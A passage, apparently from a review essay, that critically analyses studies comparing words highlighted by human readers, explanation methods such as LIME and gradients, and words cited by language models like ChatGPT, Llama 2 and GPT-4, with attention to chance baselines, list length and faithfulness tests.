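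A short list has fewer chances to match. Suppose every note has 20 distinct words, readers' lists have ten words and ChatGPT's have five. Suppose also that readers and ChatGPT are equally likely to rely on the regression's word at each rank, with the invented probabilities in the second column of the table. When they don't rely on the word, it can still be on their list by chance, with a probability of 1/2 for readers and 1/4 for ChatGPT.

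| Regression's word | Real agreement, same for both | Matches with readers | Matches with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 60% | 163 | 143 |
| 2nd | 50% | 153 | 128 |
| 3rd | 30% | 133 | 97 |
| 4th | 10% | 112 | 66 |
| 5th | 0% | 102 | 51 |

The readers' count falls by 61 and ChatGPT's by 92, although the readers and ChatGPT are equally close to the regression. As real agreement fades, each count approaches its own chance level, and ChatGPT's chance level is half the readers'. List length alone could therefore produce the pattern that Venkatesh and colleagues base their conclusion on.

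ChatGPT's overlap with the readers also looks odd unless many of its lists were short. Its fourth word was among a reader's top ten in 60 to 90 notes, and its fifth in only 35 to 45. The ten words in this comparison always come from the reader's list. If ChatGPT had named a fifth word for every note, random lists would have matched it in 102 notes if each note had 20 distinct words, and in 68 if each had 30. Even if every note filled the 255-character field, which holds about 45 words, chance would produce 45 matches, and the reported figures for the fifth word are at or below that.

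Missing words would explain this. If ChatGPT gave a fifth word for only 70 to 90 of the notes, chance would produce 35 to 45 matches for 20-word notes. The same calculation for the fourth word requires 120 to 180 notes, so fewer notes would need to have a word at each successive rank, as would happen if phrases varied in length.

Another possible explanation is the splitting of phrases into single words. Splitting "fell off ladder" produces "off", and readers often skip such words, so ChatGPT's later words may have matched less than random ones would. Splitting also distorts the ranking, because the second word on the list may just be part of the first phrase. Both explanations could be partly true.

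It is therefore a hypothesis that list length caused the steep decline, but Venkatesh and colleagues could easily test it. They would divide the number of matches at each rank by the number of notes in which ChatGPT supplied a word at that rank. If the decline persisted, they would have much better evidence that ChatGPT's later words differ from people's.

### Shared words and different codes

Venkatesh and colleagues also combined the three batches of readers and ranked the codes from most to least overlap.

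| Lists compared | Codes from most to least overlap |
|---|---|
| Regression and readers | CUT, STRUCK, MOTORVEHICLE, OTHER, FALL, BURN |
| ChatGPT and readers | FALL, CUT, BURN, STRUCK, MOTORVEHICLE, OTHER |
| Regression and ChatGPT | BURN, CUT, FALL, STRUCK, MOTORVEHICLE, OTHER |

The regression and the readers shared the most words on CUT and STRUCK, yet these are two of the codes on which their accuracy differed most. The regression got 27 of the 34 STRUCK notes right, while readers in the third batch got 11, so their codes must have differed on at least 16 notes. On CUT, the regression and readers in the first batch must have disagreed on at least eight notes.

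For BURN, by contrast, the readers and the regression shared the fewest words, even though they must often have chosen the same code, since the readers were right about 91% of the time and the regression 74%. Judging by these three codes, high word overlap is a poor guide to whether a person and a classifier will give the same answer.

Venkatesh and colleagues offer a sensible explanation for CUT and STRUCK. Both kinds of accident often involve a person and a tool, so people and the regression may rely on the same words but choose different codes. In an invented note such as "hammer slipped, hit thumb, deep laceration", both would pick "hammer", "hit" and "laceration". A reader who gives most weight to the injury will choose CUT, while a classifier trained on thousands of notes that mention hammers may choose STRUCK. Their word lists would still be identical, because the lists don't record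 which code each word supports or how strongly.

This explanation is about individual notes, but the published figures are totals for each code. The explanation would be more convincing if Venkatesh and colleagues had separated the notes that a reader and the regression coded the same way from those they coded differently. If overlap was just as high in the second group, that would show that shared words don't imply a shared decision.

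Differences in note length could also affect the ranking of the codes. "Cut finger on knife" describes an accident completely, and a reader's top ten would include every word of it. A car crash usually takes longer to describe. Longer notes could explain why MOTORVEHICLE and OTHER came last in both comparisons that involved ChatGPT, though OTHER's lack of typical vocabulary may be enough to explain its position. With only 34 notes per code, small differences in rank could be due to chance.

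### Agreement between language models

Venkatesh and colleagues compared the top three words of Llama 2 and GPT-4 with ChatGPT-3.5's top three.

| Word | Llama 2's word is in ChatGPT-3.5's top three | GPT-4's word is in ChatGPT-3.5's top three |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 75% | 73% |
| 2nd | 68% | 60% |
| 3rd | 55% | 55% |

These percentages are much stronger evidence of agreement than the readers' matches, because three words picked at random from a 20-word note have only a 15% chance of including a given word. The three percentages for Llama 2 add up to an average of 1.98 shared words out of three, compared with 0.45 for random lists. Corrected for chance, the agreement is 0.60 for Llama 2 and 0.56 for GPT-4.

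A stricter baseline doesn't change much. If every model chose only from the eight most informative words in a note, chance would produce a match 38% of the time, and Llama 2's corrected agreement would still be 0.46. The agreement would be in doubt only if the three "words" from ChatGPT-3.5 were long phrases and any word in them counted as a match. With ten words to match against, chance would produce a match 50% of the time, which is close to the 55% for the third word but well below the 75% for the first.

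Nakayashiki and Watanabe similarly found that newer models agreed with each other more than readers did about which sentences were important. But the injury study has no figure for the overlap between two readers' top three words, so we can't tell whether the models in that study agreed more than people did.

Despite their agreement on words, the models must have chosen different codes for at least 16 notes, because GPT-4 was right on 16 fewer than ChatGPT-3.5. Venkatesh and colleagues don't explain why GPT-4 did worse. It may have taken the question about the "type of injury" more literally, but checking this would require a list of its errors.

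### Deleting the words ChatGPT cited

To check whether the words ChatGPT cited mattered, Venkatesh and colleagues deleted them from the notes and had ChatGPT classify what was left. Its accuracy fell from 77% to 53% without the first cited word and to 34% without the first three. They conclude that the three words had "considerable predictive weightage".

Removing the first word lowered accuracy by 24 percentage points, and removing the next two lowered it by another 19. Accuracy was still 34%, twice what guessing would achieve, so the rest of the note contained some clues.

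Venkatesh and colleagues don't report how much accuracy falls when random words are deleted. If they removed three single words, this control would probably not have changed the conclusion. Three random words from a 20-word note would include ChatGPT's first word only 15% of the time. Deleting that word lowered accuracy by 24 points, so it would contribute less than 4 points to the average drop from random deletion. Deleting other words would add something, but hardly enough to reach 43 points. If they removed three whole phrases, however, they may have deleted up to ten words, or half the note. Deleting that many random words would remove ChatGPT's first word half the time, along with much of the context, and could lower accuracy a lot.

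The deletion test also measured accuracy against the official code, whereas a test of faithfulness should record how often the model changes its own answer. ChatGPT was wrong on almost a quarter of the notes before any words were deleted. If deleting a word changed one wrong answer to another, accuracy stayed the same, and if it changed a wrong answer to the right one, accuracy rose, even though the word had influenced ChatGPT in both cases. Venkatesh and colleagues also don't mention whether they entered each reduced note in a new conversation, which Madsen and colleagues consider necessary.

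A more basic problem is that "fell" helps any reader recognize a fall, so deleting it would also hurt the regression and the participants. The drop in ChatGPT's accuracy therefore shows that it can pick out words that indicate the cause of an accident, as the prompt asked, but not that it has special knowledge of its own decisions. One could test for such knowledge by deleting the regression's or the readers' top three words instead and testing ChatGPT again. If its accuracy dropped as much, its own list would be no more informative about its decisions than the other lists.

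### Newer models

ChatGPT-3.5 was released in 2022, and Llama 2 and GPT-4 in 2023, so all three are several generations behind the models people use now. Their accuracy is weak evidence of how a current model would perform on the same notes. A newer model would also be more likely to return exactly ten single words when asked to.

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with a current model. The closest work is *Evaluating ChatGPT-4o's Reasoning in Ocular Injury Using NEISS Data*, which examines a somewhat later model's accuracy and reasoning in triaging 2,145 eye injuries from a US injury database. It uses different data and doesn't compare gaze words, LIME and cited words.

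A replication wouldn't require new participants, because the gaze recordings and the regression's word lists already exist. It would only need to give a current model the 204 notes and the definitions that participants read, then ask for a fixed number of single words ranked by importance. Publishing the length of each note and the overlap between its three readers would supply the baselines that the original study lacks.

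## Studies comparing highlighted words with words from models

The injury-coding experiment has no published human ceiling. Studies in which people highlight words are more likely to report one. They also avoid the problem that readers look longer at long or misspelt words, but they depend on people knowing which words they relied on.

### Restaurant reviews and early neural networks

In *Human Attention Maps for Text Classification*, Sen, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2020) collected highlights for 5,000 Yelp restaurant reviews. Three crowd workers labelled each review as positive or negative and highlighted the words that indicated this. Sen and colleagues then trained several recurrent neural networks, an older design that processes a text one word at a time, on the same task and compared their attention weights with the highlights. One version processed the text only from left to right,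 and another processed it in both directions.

Sen and colleagues measured agreement by AUROC, for which chance is 0.5.

| AUROC | 50-word reviews | 100-word reviews | 200-word reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.73–0.75 | 0.71–0.74 | 0.69–0.71 |
| Two-way network and one person | 0.69–0.70 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.61 |
| Two-way network and the consensus | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Left-to-right network and one person | 0.57–0.59 | 0.57–0.59 | 0.60 |

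In the 50-word reviews, people highlighted 10 to 12 words each. For two lists of that size, an AUROC of 0.73 corresponds to about six shared words, or a kappa of 0.4 to 0.5. Random lists would share 2.4 words on average. Even on very short reviews with an obvious verdict, each person left out nearly half the words the other highlighted.

The two-way network seems to come close to this human ceiling, but the comparison favours the network. It gives every word a score, so it gets credit for ranking a highlighted word just below its top ten. A person's list only has a yes or no for each word, so all the words left out are tied. If the annotators had ranked every word, their agreement with each other would probably have been higher than 0.75.

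The network's AUROC of 0.79 against the consensus doesn't show that it did better than a person either. Sen and colleagues define the consensus as the words that all three annotators highlighted, about five in a 50-word review. These are the most obvious words, so they should be easier for a network to predict than the ones only one person chose. There is no fair human figure to compare with 0.79, because each annotator's list contains all the consensus words by definition, which alone would give an annotator an AUROC of about 0.93.

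The left-to-right network agreed much less with people, even though it classified 91% of the 50-word reviews correctly, just below the two-way network's 93%. In negative reviews, it chose 2.28 positive words for every negative one, while people chose 0.20 and the two-way network chose 0.19. This may be because a left-to-right network's internal state at any word summarises everything before it, so it could respond to "terrible" by giving a high weight to a later word. In that case, the attention weights would not reliably show which words it used. Either way, a classifier's accuracy is a poor guide to whether its evidence words will look sensible to people.

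People and the two-way network also selected the same kinds of words. Adjectives made up 24% of the words people highlighted and 23% of those the network selected. Sen and colleagues report that adjectives make up only 2% of the words in the reviews, but their percentages for all parts of speech add up to just 32%, so the true figure is probably nearer 6%. Even at 6%, adjectives would be about four times as common among the selected words as in the reviews.

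Agreement fell as the reviews got longer, and it fell more for the network than for people. As length rose from 50 to 200 words, the AUROC between two people dropped from about 0.74 to 0.70, while the two-way network's dropped from 0.69 to 0.61. The network's accuracy also fell, from 93% to 88%. Sen and colleagues suggest that longer reviews contain more conflicting opinions. In one mixed review, an annotator who chose "positive" highlighted "go for it", and another who chose "negative" highlighted "otherwise look elsewhere".

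### One hundred retrainings of the same classifier

If Sen and colleagues had trained the same network again, it might have classified the reviews just as well using different words. Bogaert, Escouflaire and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Variability in Text Classification*, tested how much this matters by training one classifier 100 times. The classifier was CamemBERT, a French relative of BERT with 110 million parameters. The paper calls it a large language model, though it outputs a label rather than text. Every version learned to tell news from opinion using the same 8,000 Belgian newspaper articles, and only the random seed differed, which changed the order of the articles during training. Bogaert and colleagues then used layer-wise relevance propagation to score the words in ten excerpts of 69 to 129 tokens.

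Bogaert and colleagues also had 42 French speakers, 26 of them journalism students, classify the same ten excerpts, though one person skipped four. The participants highlighted the words behind their decision in yellow, orange or red, depending on each word's importance. Of 60 original excerpts, all the students had classified 16 the same way, and the researchers selected the ten from those 16. The ten were therefore unusually clear cases for people, which may have made their highlights more consistent.

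To measure agreement within a group, Bogaert and colleagues take one explanation, meaning one person's or one model's scores for all the words in a text. They calculate its correlation with the average of all the other explanations in the group, repeat this for every explanation, and average the results:

similarity = (1/m) × Σ corr(aᵢ, average of the other m − 1 explanations)

Here aᵢ is the list of word scores from person or model i, and m is the size of the group. The similarity is 1 if all the explanations are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

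This similarity score is higher than the typical correlation between two individuals because averaging removes much of the individual variation. If every pair in a large group has a correlation of ρ, the similarity is about √ρ. A similarity of 0.70 corresponds to a correlation of 0.49 between two individuals, and a similarity of 0.45 to a correlation of 0.20.

Bogaert and colleagues calculated the similarity once with all the words and once with only each explanation's top word, setting the other scores to zero. If the same word had the highest score in 30 of the 100 models and the top words in the rest varied widely, the top-word similarity would be about 0.3.

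Similarity was lower for the top word than for all the words among both people and models, but it fell much further for the models. The models agreed more than people did when all the words counted, but less on the single most important word. The top-word result probably understates people's agreement, because they often marked several words in red and the method treats each of these in turn as the top word. If everyone marked the same three-word phrase in red, their top-word similarity would be only about 0.57, even though they agreed perfectly. This doesn't affect the models, because each has just one top word.

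With all the words included, the models' similarity was between 0.6 and 0.8 for news and between 0.4 and 0.5 for opinion. By the calculation above, two models would have a correlation of roughly 0.2 on a typical opinion piece. That is very low, given that the 100 models differ only in the order of their training articles and all chose the same label on eight of the ten excerpts. When models choose the same labels but rely on different words, researchers call it the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. People, unlike the models, agreed slightly more on opinion than on news, perhaps because opinion pieces contain more obvious signs of the writer's attitude.

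People and models also emphasised different kinds of words. In one news excerpt, people mainly highlighted sources, dates and numbers, while the models gave more weight to quotation marks and the verb "commente" ("comments"). In an opinion piece, people highlighted judgemental verbs such as "gausser" ("mock"), while the models gave more weight to connectives such as "toutefois" ("however") and "car" ("because"). Unlike people, the models also gave high scores to the first and last tokens of sentences. Quotation verbs and connectives are reasonable evidence of genre, so the words the models emphasised weren't necessarily worse than those people highlighted.

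All 42 people recognized one opinion piece as opinion, but 57 of the 100 models classified it as news. Those 57 models gave the most weight to the verb in the excerpt's only quoted sentence, presumably because quotations are common in news. The 43 models that chose "opinion" agreed most on "raison", from a phrase meaning "to be right to", which was also the word people considered most important. Apart from the first two tokens of the text, the two groups of models shared almost no top words, so in this case the models' evidence words did reflect their decisions.

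Bogaert and colleagues also tried to make the models' scores look more like human highlights. They converted the scores into four levels, with as many words at each level as people had marked in the corresponding colour. This brought the similarity among models closer to the similarity among people, and they conclude that such processing can improve the alignment between models and human reasoning. But the similarity score compares models only with other models and people only with other people. Two groups can be equally consistent while relying on entirely different words, so the score can't show that the models' choices moved closer to people's. Bogaert and colleagues also caution that part of the change may come from ties between words at the same level.

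These results make any comparison with a single trained network less certain, because another training run could produce a different list of evidence words without changing the label. Researchers can average over several runs to address this. Human explanations can also vary. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on explanations by language models, objects to scoring a model against one human explanation as if it were the only valid one, and recommends evaluations that allow for several.

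### Words cited by four open models

Most people now use language models that classify from an instruction. In the 2026 version of their paper, Brandl and Eberle compared the words that four open models cited with the words people had highlighted, using kappa to measure agreement. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, identified signs of forced labour in news articles, and checked claims about climate change.

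| Task | Kappa between cited and highlighted words |
|---|---|
| English film reviews | mostly 0.4–0.6 |
| News articles about forced labour | 0.12–0.48 |
| Claims about climate change | 0.12–0.24 |

Agreement on the film reviews is similar to that between two people on Sen and colleagues' 50-word restaurant reviews. The film reviews are very short, with an average of 18 tokens in one of the two English sets, so there are few words to choose from, and one or two are usually enough to classify the review. The news articles are longer and harder to classify. Checking a claim about the climate requires comparing it with evidence, and people may reasonably disagree about which words matter in that comparison.

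Brandl and Eberle also masked evidence words to test whether the models' classifications depended on them. They conclude that the cited words are a faithful subset of the text, meaning that they include words the classification depends on, though not necessarily all of them. The explainers they tested, by contrast, often gave their highest scores to structural and formatting tokens, which organize a text or prompt but don't indicate the text's category.

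People would never highlight such tokens, so explainers that select them will score badly on plausibility, even though they may be right about the model. CamemBERT's high scores for the beginnings and ends of sentences suggest that the pattern isn't limited to chat models. A model may use these tokens to store information from the surrounding words, so they would matter to the calculation without being evidence in the ordinary sense. Low agreement between an explainer and human highlights can therefore mean that the model relies on unexpected words, that it stores information in unexpected places, or that the explainer is wrong.

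These results may not generalize. Brandl and Eberle analysed only texts that the models had classified correctly. People and models probably agree more on such texts, since both are selecting evidence for the same label, and the results don't show which words a model cites when it misclassifies a text. The models were also small compared with the leading commercial ones.

The film reviews may have been in the models' training data too. They come from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a popular dataset that includes people's ratings of individual phrases as well as whole sentences. A model trained on it could have learned which phrases people find positive or negative, as well as the reviews' labels. The articles about forced labour are less likely to have been in the training data, which might partly explain the lower agreement on that task.

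### Two versions of one paper with different conclusions

*Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues, 2024) examines whether cited words or explainers' words match human highlights better. The first version concluded that cited words did, but the second, from October 2024, concluded that explainers' words matched better in most cases, especially after the models were trained further on the task.

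The October version uses three datasets. In e-SNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. FEVER contains claims that a passage of evidence either supports or refutes. MedicalBios contains short biographies of people in five medical occupations. Fayyaz and colleagues told each model the correct label and asked it for the k most important words, where k was the number of words people had highlighted. For the three open models, they also calculated attention weights, plain gradients and gradient times input.

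The table shows F1 scores, multiplied by 100, for the cited words and for whichever explainer scored highest.

| Dataset and model | Cited words | Best explainer | Cited words after training | Best explainer after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **e-SNLI** (random words: 26.5) | | | | |
| Mistral 7B | 40.1 | 46.5 | 35.3 | 49.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 45.7 | 35.4 | 44.3 | 46.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.1 | 44.6 | 30.0 | 49.2 |
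| **FEVER** (random words: 33.9) | | | | |
| Mistral 7B | 26.2 | 38.0 | 26.5 | 40.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 20.9 | 32.2 | 20.4 | 38.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 28.8 | 35.3 | 32.6 | 36.3 |
| **MedicalBios** (random words: 22.0) | | | | |
| Mistral 7B | 44.1 | 40.8 | 45.0 | 46.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 49.8 | 37.8 | 50.5 | 35.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 45.6 | 59.8 | 46.7 |

Much of the reversal comes from FEVER, which was not in the first version. Before training, cited words do better in four of the six comparisons that exclude FEVER, in line with the original conclusion, but explainers do better in five of the full nine. After training, explainers do better in seven of the nine.

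However, the FEVER results are weak evidence that explainers agree with people. Before training, the best explainer scored only 4.1 points above random words for Mistral and 1.4 points above for Llama 3, and it scored below random words for Llama 2. The explainers scored higher than the cited words mainly because the cited words scored so low.

Cited words oddly score lower than random ones, possibly because the models' lists were short. Random words score 33.9 on FEVER, which suggests that people highlighted about a third of the text. Suppose they highlighted 20 words out of 60. Twenty random words would have an average F1 of 0.33, but eight would average only 0.19, because they can't cover many of the 20. An explainer always supplies the number of words researchers want, but a language model may not. Fayyaz and colleagues report that models sometimes returned the wrong number of words or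 words that weren't in the text. Short lists would lower the scores here, as they may have lowered ChatGPT's in the injury-coding experiment.

A less visible change was to the label the explainers had to explain. In the first version, the prompt for cited words contained the correct label, while the explainers were applied to the label the model had predicted. Human highlights justify the correct label, but on e-SNLI the untrained open models predicted it only 31% to 38% of the time, about as often as guessing would, so the explainers were usually explaining a different label. The October version used the correct label for both methods when measuring agreement with people. This made the comparison much fairer and could have favoured the explainers even without a new dataset.

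Fayyaz and colleagues also shortened the prompts and trained the open models for ten epochs, or passes through the training data. On e-SNLI and FEVER, gradient times input agreed more with people as the models became more accurate, whereas agreement for cited words showed no consistent trend. Llama 3's score for cited words on e-SNLI fell from 43.1 to 30.0, which is barely better than random. The score may have fallen because the training taught the model to answer every prompt with a single label, making it worse at following an instruction to list words.

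The October conclusion holds for these small open models after training, but not for language models in general. The words GPT-4 Turbo cited scored 52.5 on e-SNLI, 43.2 on FEVER and 60.8 on MedicalBios, higher than any explainer's score for any open model, with or without training. Fayyaz and colleagues couldn't apply the explainers to GPT-4 Turbo because they had no access to its internal calculations. GPT-4 Turbo is now several generations old.

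The high scores for cited words also don't show that the models used those words to classify the text, because the models were told the label. On e-SNLI, the open models usually would not have chosen that label themselves, yet the words they cited still agreed with people's choices well beyond chance. Evidently, they could recognize good evidence for an answer they couldn't find themselves.

To test faithfulness, Fayyaz and colleagues had the models explain their own predictions, masked the evidence words, and counted how often the prediction changed. Before training, the test was useless on e-SNLI for Mistral and Llama 2. Masking every word changed none of their predictions, because each model mostly chose the same label regardless of the text. The test was more informative after training.

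| Words masked in e-SNLI, after training | Mistral | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words cited by the model | 16% | 33% | 22% |
| Top words by gradient times input | 41% | 46% | 46% |
| Words highlighted by people | 50% | 50% | 51% |
| Random words | 27% | 27% | 28% |
| All words | 69% | 57% | 81% |

Fayyaz and colleagues conclude that explainers are more faithful than cited words, and after training this was true for every model and dataset they tested. But masking the words that Mistral and Llama 3 cited changed fewer predictions than masking random words, which again suggests that some lists were too short. They let each method mask at most k words, so fewer would have been masked when a model returned fewer than k usable words.

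Masking the words people had highlighted changed the most predictions, beating the best explainer in seven of the nine combinations of model and dataset after training and tying with it in another. This makes sense on e-SNLI, even though people know nothing about the inside of the model. If one sentence mentions five children and the other mentions ten, any competent reader or model needs "five" and "ten" to see the contradiction. But Carton, Rathore and Tan, in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, found that across several datasets and models human rationales did not necessarily score highly on tests of how words affect a model's output.

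### Text length, obvious keywords and instructions

Correcting Fayyaz and colleagues' F1 scores for chance puts them on roughly the same scale as Brandl and Eberle's kappas. With a chance score of 22.0, GPT-4 Turbo's 60.8 on MedicalBios becomes (60.8 − 22.0)/(100 − 22.0), or 0.50.

| Task | Chance-corrected agreement between cited and highlighted words |
|---|---|
| Sentiment of English film reviews | mostly 0.4–0.6 |
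| Occupation in medical biographies | 0.28–0.50 |
| Relation between two sentences (e-SNLI) | 0.18–0.35 |
| Forced labour in news articles | 0.12–0.48 |
| Claims about climate change | 0.12–0.24 |
| Claims checked against a passage (FEVER) | −0.20–0.14 |

The figures for Brandl and Eberle's tasks cover four open models, and those for the other three tasks cover the five models Fayyaz and colleagues tested, before any further training. Because the models and prompts differ, small differences between rows mean little, but the overall range is wide.

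Text length explains part of the low agreement. Kappa already corrects for random lists overlapping less in long texts, so something else must be lowering the agreement. One likely cause is repetition, since a long text often contains more good evidence than anyone needs to mark. Suppose an article contains ten equally good evidence words, and a person and a model each pick five at random. They will share 2.5 words on average, giving an F1 of 0.50 and, in a long article, almost the same kappa. If the article contains 20 such words, the average falls to 1.25 and F1 to 0.25. In both cases, the two lists come from the same set of evidence words and differ only in which ones were picked. Low agreement on a long text is therefore weaker evidence of a real difference than low agreement on a short one.

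Obvious keywords seem to matter at least as much. Every model's cited words agreed more with people's on the medical biographies than on e-SNLI, even though the biographies are generally longer than e-SNLI's sentence pairs. One surgeon's biography mentions "surgical training" and "MRCS", a surgical qualification, and both people and models tend to choose such words. In e-SNLI, the evidence lies in the relation between two sentences. To show that "five children" contradicts "ten children", one person may mark only the numbers and another may include the nouns. People checking a claim against a whole passage have even more ways to mark the same evidence.

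High agreement is weaker evidence that people and models work in similar ways when the task has obvious keywords. If "surgical" is the only word in a biography that points to an occupation, a person, a simple word-counting program and a large language model will all select it, however differently they work.

The instructions given to annotators can also change agreement. Sen and colleagues tested two procedures with eight participants before their main study. When participants had to read the whole review before highlighting anything, they agreed on 73% of phrases, compared with 69% when they could highlight as they read. The difference and the group were both small, but Sen and colleagues used this result to choose the procedure for all 5,000 reviews. Even with the chosen procedure, some annotators marked single words and others whole sentences.

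Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, studied these effects in controlled experiments on two widely used datasets. They varied the qualifications required of crowd workers and gave well-qualified workers different instructions for the same task. Both changes affected which words people highlighted. Some explainers scored better against the highlights produced under a particular set of instructions, so the choice of instructions can affect which explainer seems best.

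The accident note about the ladder shows how this can happen. Suppose one group of annotators must mark only the words that settle the label, and chooses "fell" and "slipped". A second group must mark every word that supports the label, and adds "ladder", "wet" and "climbed". The explainer from the earlier example ranks the words "fell", "concrete", "ladder", "slipped", "wrist". Another explainer ranks them "fell", "slipped", "garage", "third", "six". For each group, both explainers supply as many of their top-ranked words as the annotators marked.

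| Instruction to annotators | F1 of the earlier explainer | F1 of the other explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Mark only the words that settle the label | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Mark everything that supports the label | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The other explainer wins under the first instruction and loses under the second, though neither explainer has changed.

The design of the highlighting tool may also matter. In *Explaining Why*, Sullivan, Brackenbury and colleagues had 332 people label ten film reviews each. They varied the instructions and the word-selection task to study how these choices and the features of the interface affect human rationales. Bogaert and colleagues gave their participants three colours to mark levels of importance. Participants used red most often, then orange, then yellow, perhaps because the three levels were hard to tell apart. With a single colour, the least important highlighted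 words would have counted as much as the most important ones.

Chiang and Lee want researchers to publish the full details of how they collected their highlights. Without the instructions given to annotators, readers can't tell whether a low F1 score means that a model chose poor evidence or that the annotators were told to stop after the first good word.

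## Comparisons between explainers and the words a model cites

Researchers can also compare evidence words without collecting any from people. For a single model, they can compare the lists from two explainers, or compare one explainer's list with the words the model cites. They can also compare lists from two different models.

Two lists of the words behind the same decision by the same model should overlap a lot. If they don't, one of them may be wrong, or the two methods may define a word's contribution differently. In the forecast based on two investments, for example, the plain gradient and gradient times input rank the investments in opposite orders, and each is correct by its own definition. Agreement is reassuring only if the methods could err in different ways, since two explainers that both favour long words will agree on long words whatever the model does.

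### Six explainers applied to one news classifier

Krishna and colleagues trained a recurrent neural network to sort news sentences into four topics with 91% accuracy, then applied six explainers to 7,600 of its predictions. Two of them, LIME and KernelSHAP, delete words. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values with a reweighted version of LIME's regression. The other four use gradients: the plain gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over points close to the input.

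With lists of 11 words, most pairs of explainers had a rank agreement below 0.1, meaning that fewer than one in ten positions held the same word on both lists. Chance would produce about 0.02 for a sentence of average length, 44 words. Feature agreement, which ignores order, was higher. The plain gradient and gradient times input shared 61% of their top words, compared with 25% for random lists, a chance-corrected agreement of 0.48. About four of the 11 words on each list were still missing from the other, even though the two methods differ by a single multiplication.

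LIME's ranking of all the words correlated at 0.4 to 0.6 with the other explainers' rankings, and KernelSHAP's at only 0.2 to 0.4. This difference is surprising because the two methods are so similar. Krishna and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between the same two explainers on photographs divided into regions. They suggest that disagreement may grow with the number of features, and a sentence probably has more words than a photograph has regions.

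Krishna and colleagues describe the effect of k only for tables of data, including one with seven features of each criminal defendant and a label for the risk of reoffending. Rank agreement fell as k increased. Random rankings of seven features have an expected rank agreement of 1/7 at every k, so chance doesn't explain the fall. The explainers agreed more about the most important features than about the rest. Feature agreement is less informative here because two lists of five features out of seven must share at least three, and random lists share 71% of their features on average.

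In the same data, the plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad measure sensitivity, while the other two measure contribution. Much of the disagreement may therefore come from this difference in what they measure, in which case more computation would not remove it.

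### How practitioners choose an explainer

Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 researchers and data scientists pairs of explanations for the same prediction about a defendant. In 68% of the responses, participants thought the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. According to the appendix, participants saw each pair of explainers applied to the defendant for whom the two rankings correlated most, so explanations for a typical defendant would presumably have disagreed more.

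Participants who saw a disagreement then said which explanation they would rely on. They chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it and gradient times input in 7%. In 38% of cases they answered "it depends". About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recently it was published, and another third concerned which explanation better matched their intuition. Of the 14 participants who had encountered such disagreements in their own work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way of resolving them and two measured faithfulness.

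Choosing an explainer by intuition can bias later comparisons with people. If a researcher tries several explainers and keeps the one whose words look most sensible, those words will tend to match the ones people highlight, even if the classifier relies on something else. However, few of the study's participants worked with text, and its seven-feature table made intuition unusually easy to apply.

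### ChatGPT's scores for its own classifications

In their 2023 experiment with 100 film-review sentences, Huang and colleagues also compared ChatGPT's own word scores with those from occlusion and LIME. Alongside each label, ChatGPT gave a confidence between 0 and 1, and it scored every word from −1 to 1. Huang and colleagues calculated the occlusion and LIME scores from changes in ChatGPT's stated confidence.

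All three methods disagreed strongly with each other, but their results on the deletion test were similar.

| Average fall in score when top words are deleted | Word scores before the label | Label before the word scores |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| LIME | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| ChatGPT's own scores | 0.19 | 0.27 |

Huang and colleagues offer two explanations. The deletion test may be unable to tell good word lists from bad ones, or all three lists may be mediocre and a much better one may exist. They found some evidence for the first. ChatGPT's confidence was usually a round number, and deleting words often left it unchanged. For example, ChatGPT gave a score of 0.90 to a review that called a film one of the greatest family-oriented fantasy-adventure movies ever, and still gave 0.80 when little remained but "One of the, movies".

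This also affects occlusion itself. When ChatGPT scored the words first, deleting a single word left its confidence unchanged for 82.6% of words, so their occlusion scores were exactly zero. In an average sentence of 18 words, only about three had nonzero scores. Huang and colleagues set k to a fifth of the sentence's length, or three words for such a sentence, so random choices among the words scored zero must have filled some of the k places.

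ChatGPT's scores also had ties. It used an average of only 2.72 different values per sentence when it scored the words first, and 5.69 when it gave the label first. In one positive review, it gave "wonderful" a score of 1 and "Ford", "deserves", "remembered", "crafting" and "portrait" 0.5 each, so the top three could be "wonderful" and any two of the other five. Two top-three lists made from these same scores, with ties broken at random, would share 1.8 words on average, a top-3 agreement of 0.60. Even an explainer that agreed perfectly with ChatGPT's scores could do no better on average.

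When ChatGPT gave the label first, its scores for this review changed. "Conflicted" rose from −0.5 to 0.8 and entered the top three. When shown scored examples, ChatGPT gave less rounded scores but tended to copy them from the examples. In one case, it gave "great" a score of 0.825 in a new sentence, the same score the word had in an example.

The wording of the prompts was also a problem, because both asked how important each word was but defined −1 as negative sentiment and 1 as positive sentiment. A word's sentiment is not the same as its importance to a decision. For example, ChatGPT correctly labelled as negative a review that began "It's never a good sign", about a film whose star is in a coma throughout. Its highest scores were 0.8 for "good" and 0.6 for "sign", while "coma" got −0.7. The top two evidence words are therefore "good" and "sign" when ranked by score, but "good" and "coma"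 when ranked by absolute value.

When Huang and colleagues asked ChatGPT for only its top words, they told it to rank them from most to least positive. For a negative review, this would put the word that best supports the label last. They ignored the order when they scored these lists, but the instruction may still have influenced which words ChatGPT picked.

For short lists, the results were slightly less even than the table suggests. When Huang and colleagues deleted only the top k words, LIME's list lowered the score by 0.17 or 0.18, depending on whether the label or the explanation came first, and ChatGPT's lists lowered it by 0.10 or 0.11. They don't report the effect of deleting random words, so it is unclear how much better any of the lists was than a random choice. The experiment does show that ties, rounding and the prompt can cause low agreement between cited words and an explainer,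 regardless of how well the model knows which words it relies on.

### Newer models asked to match records

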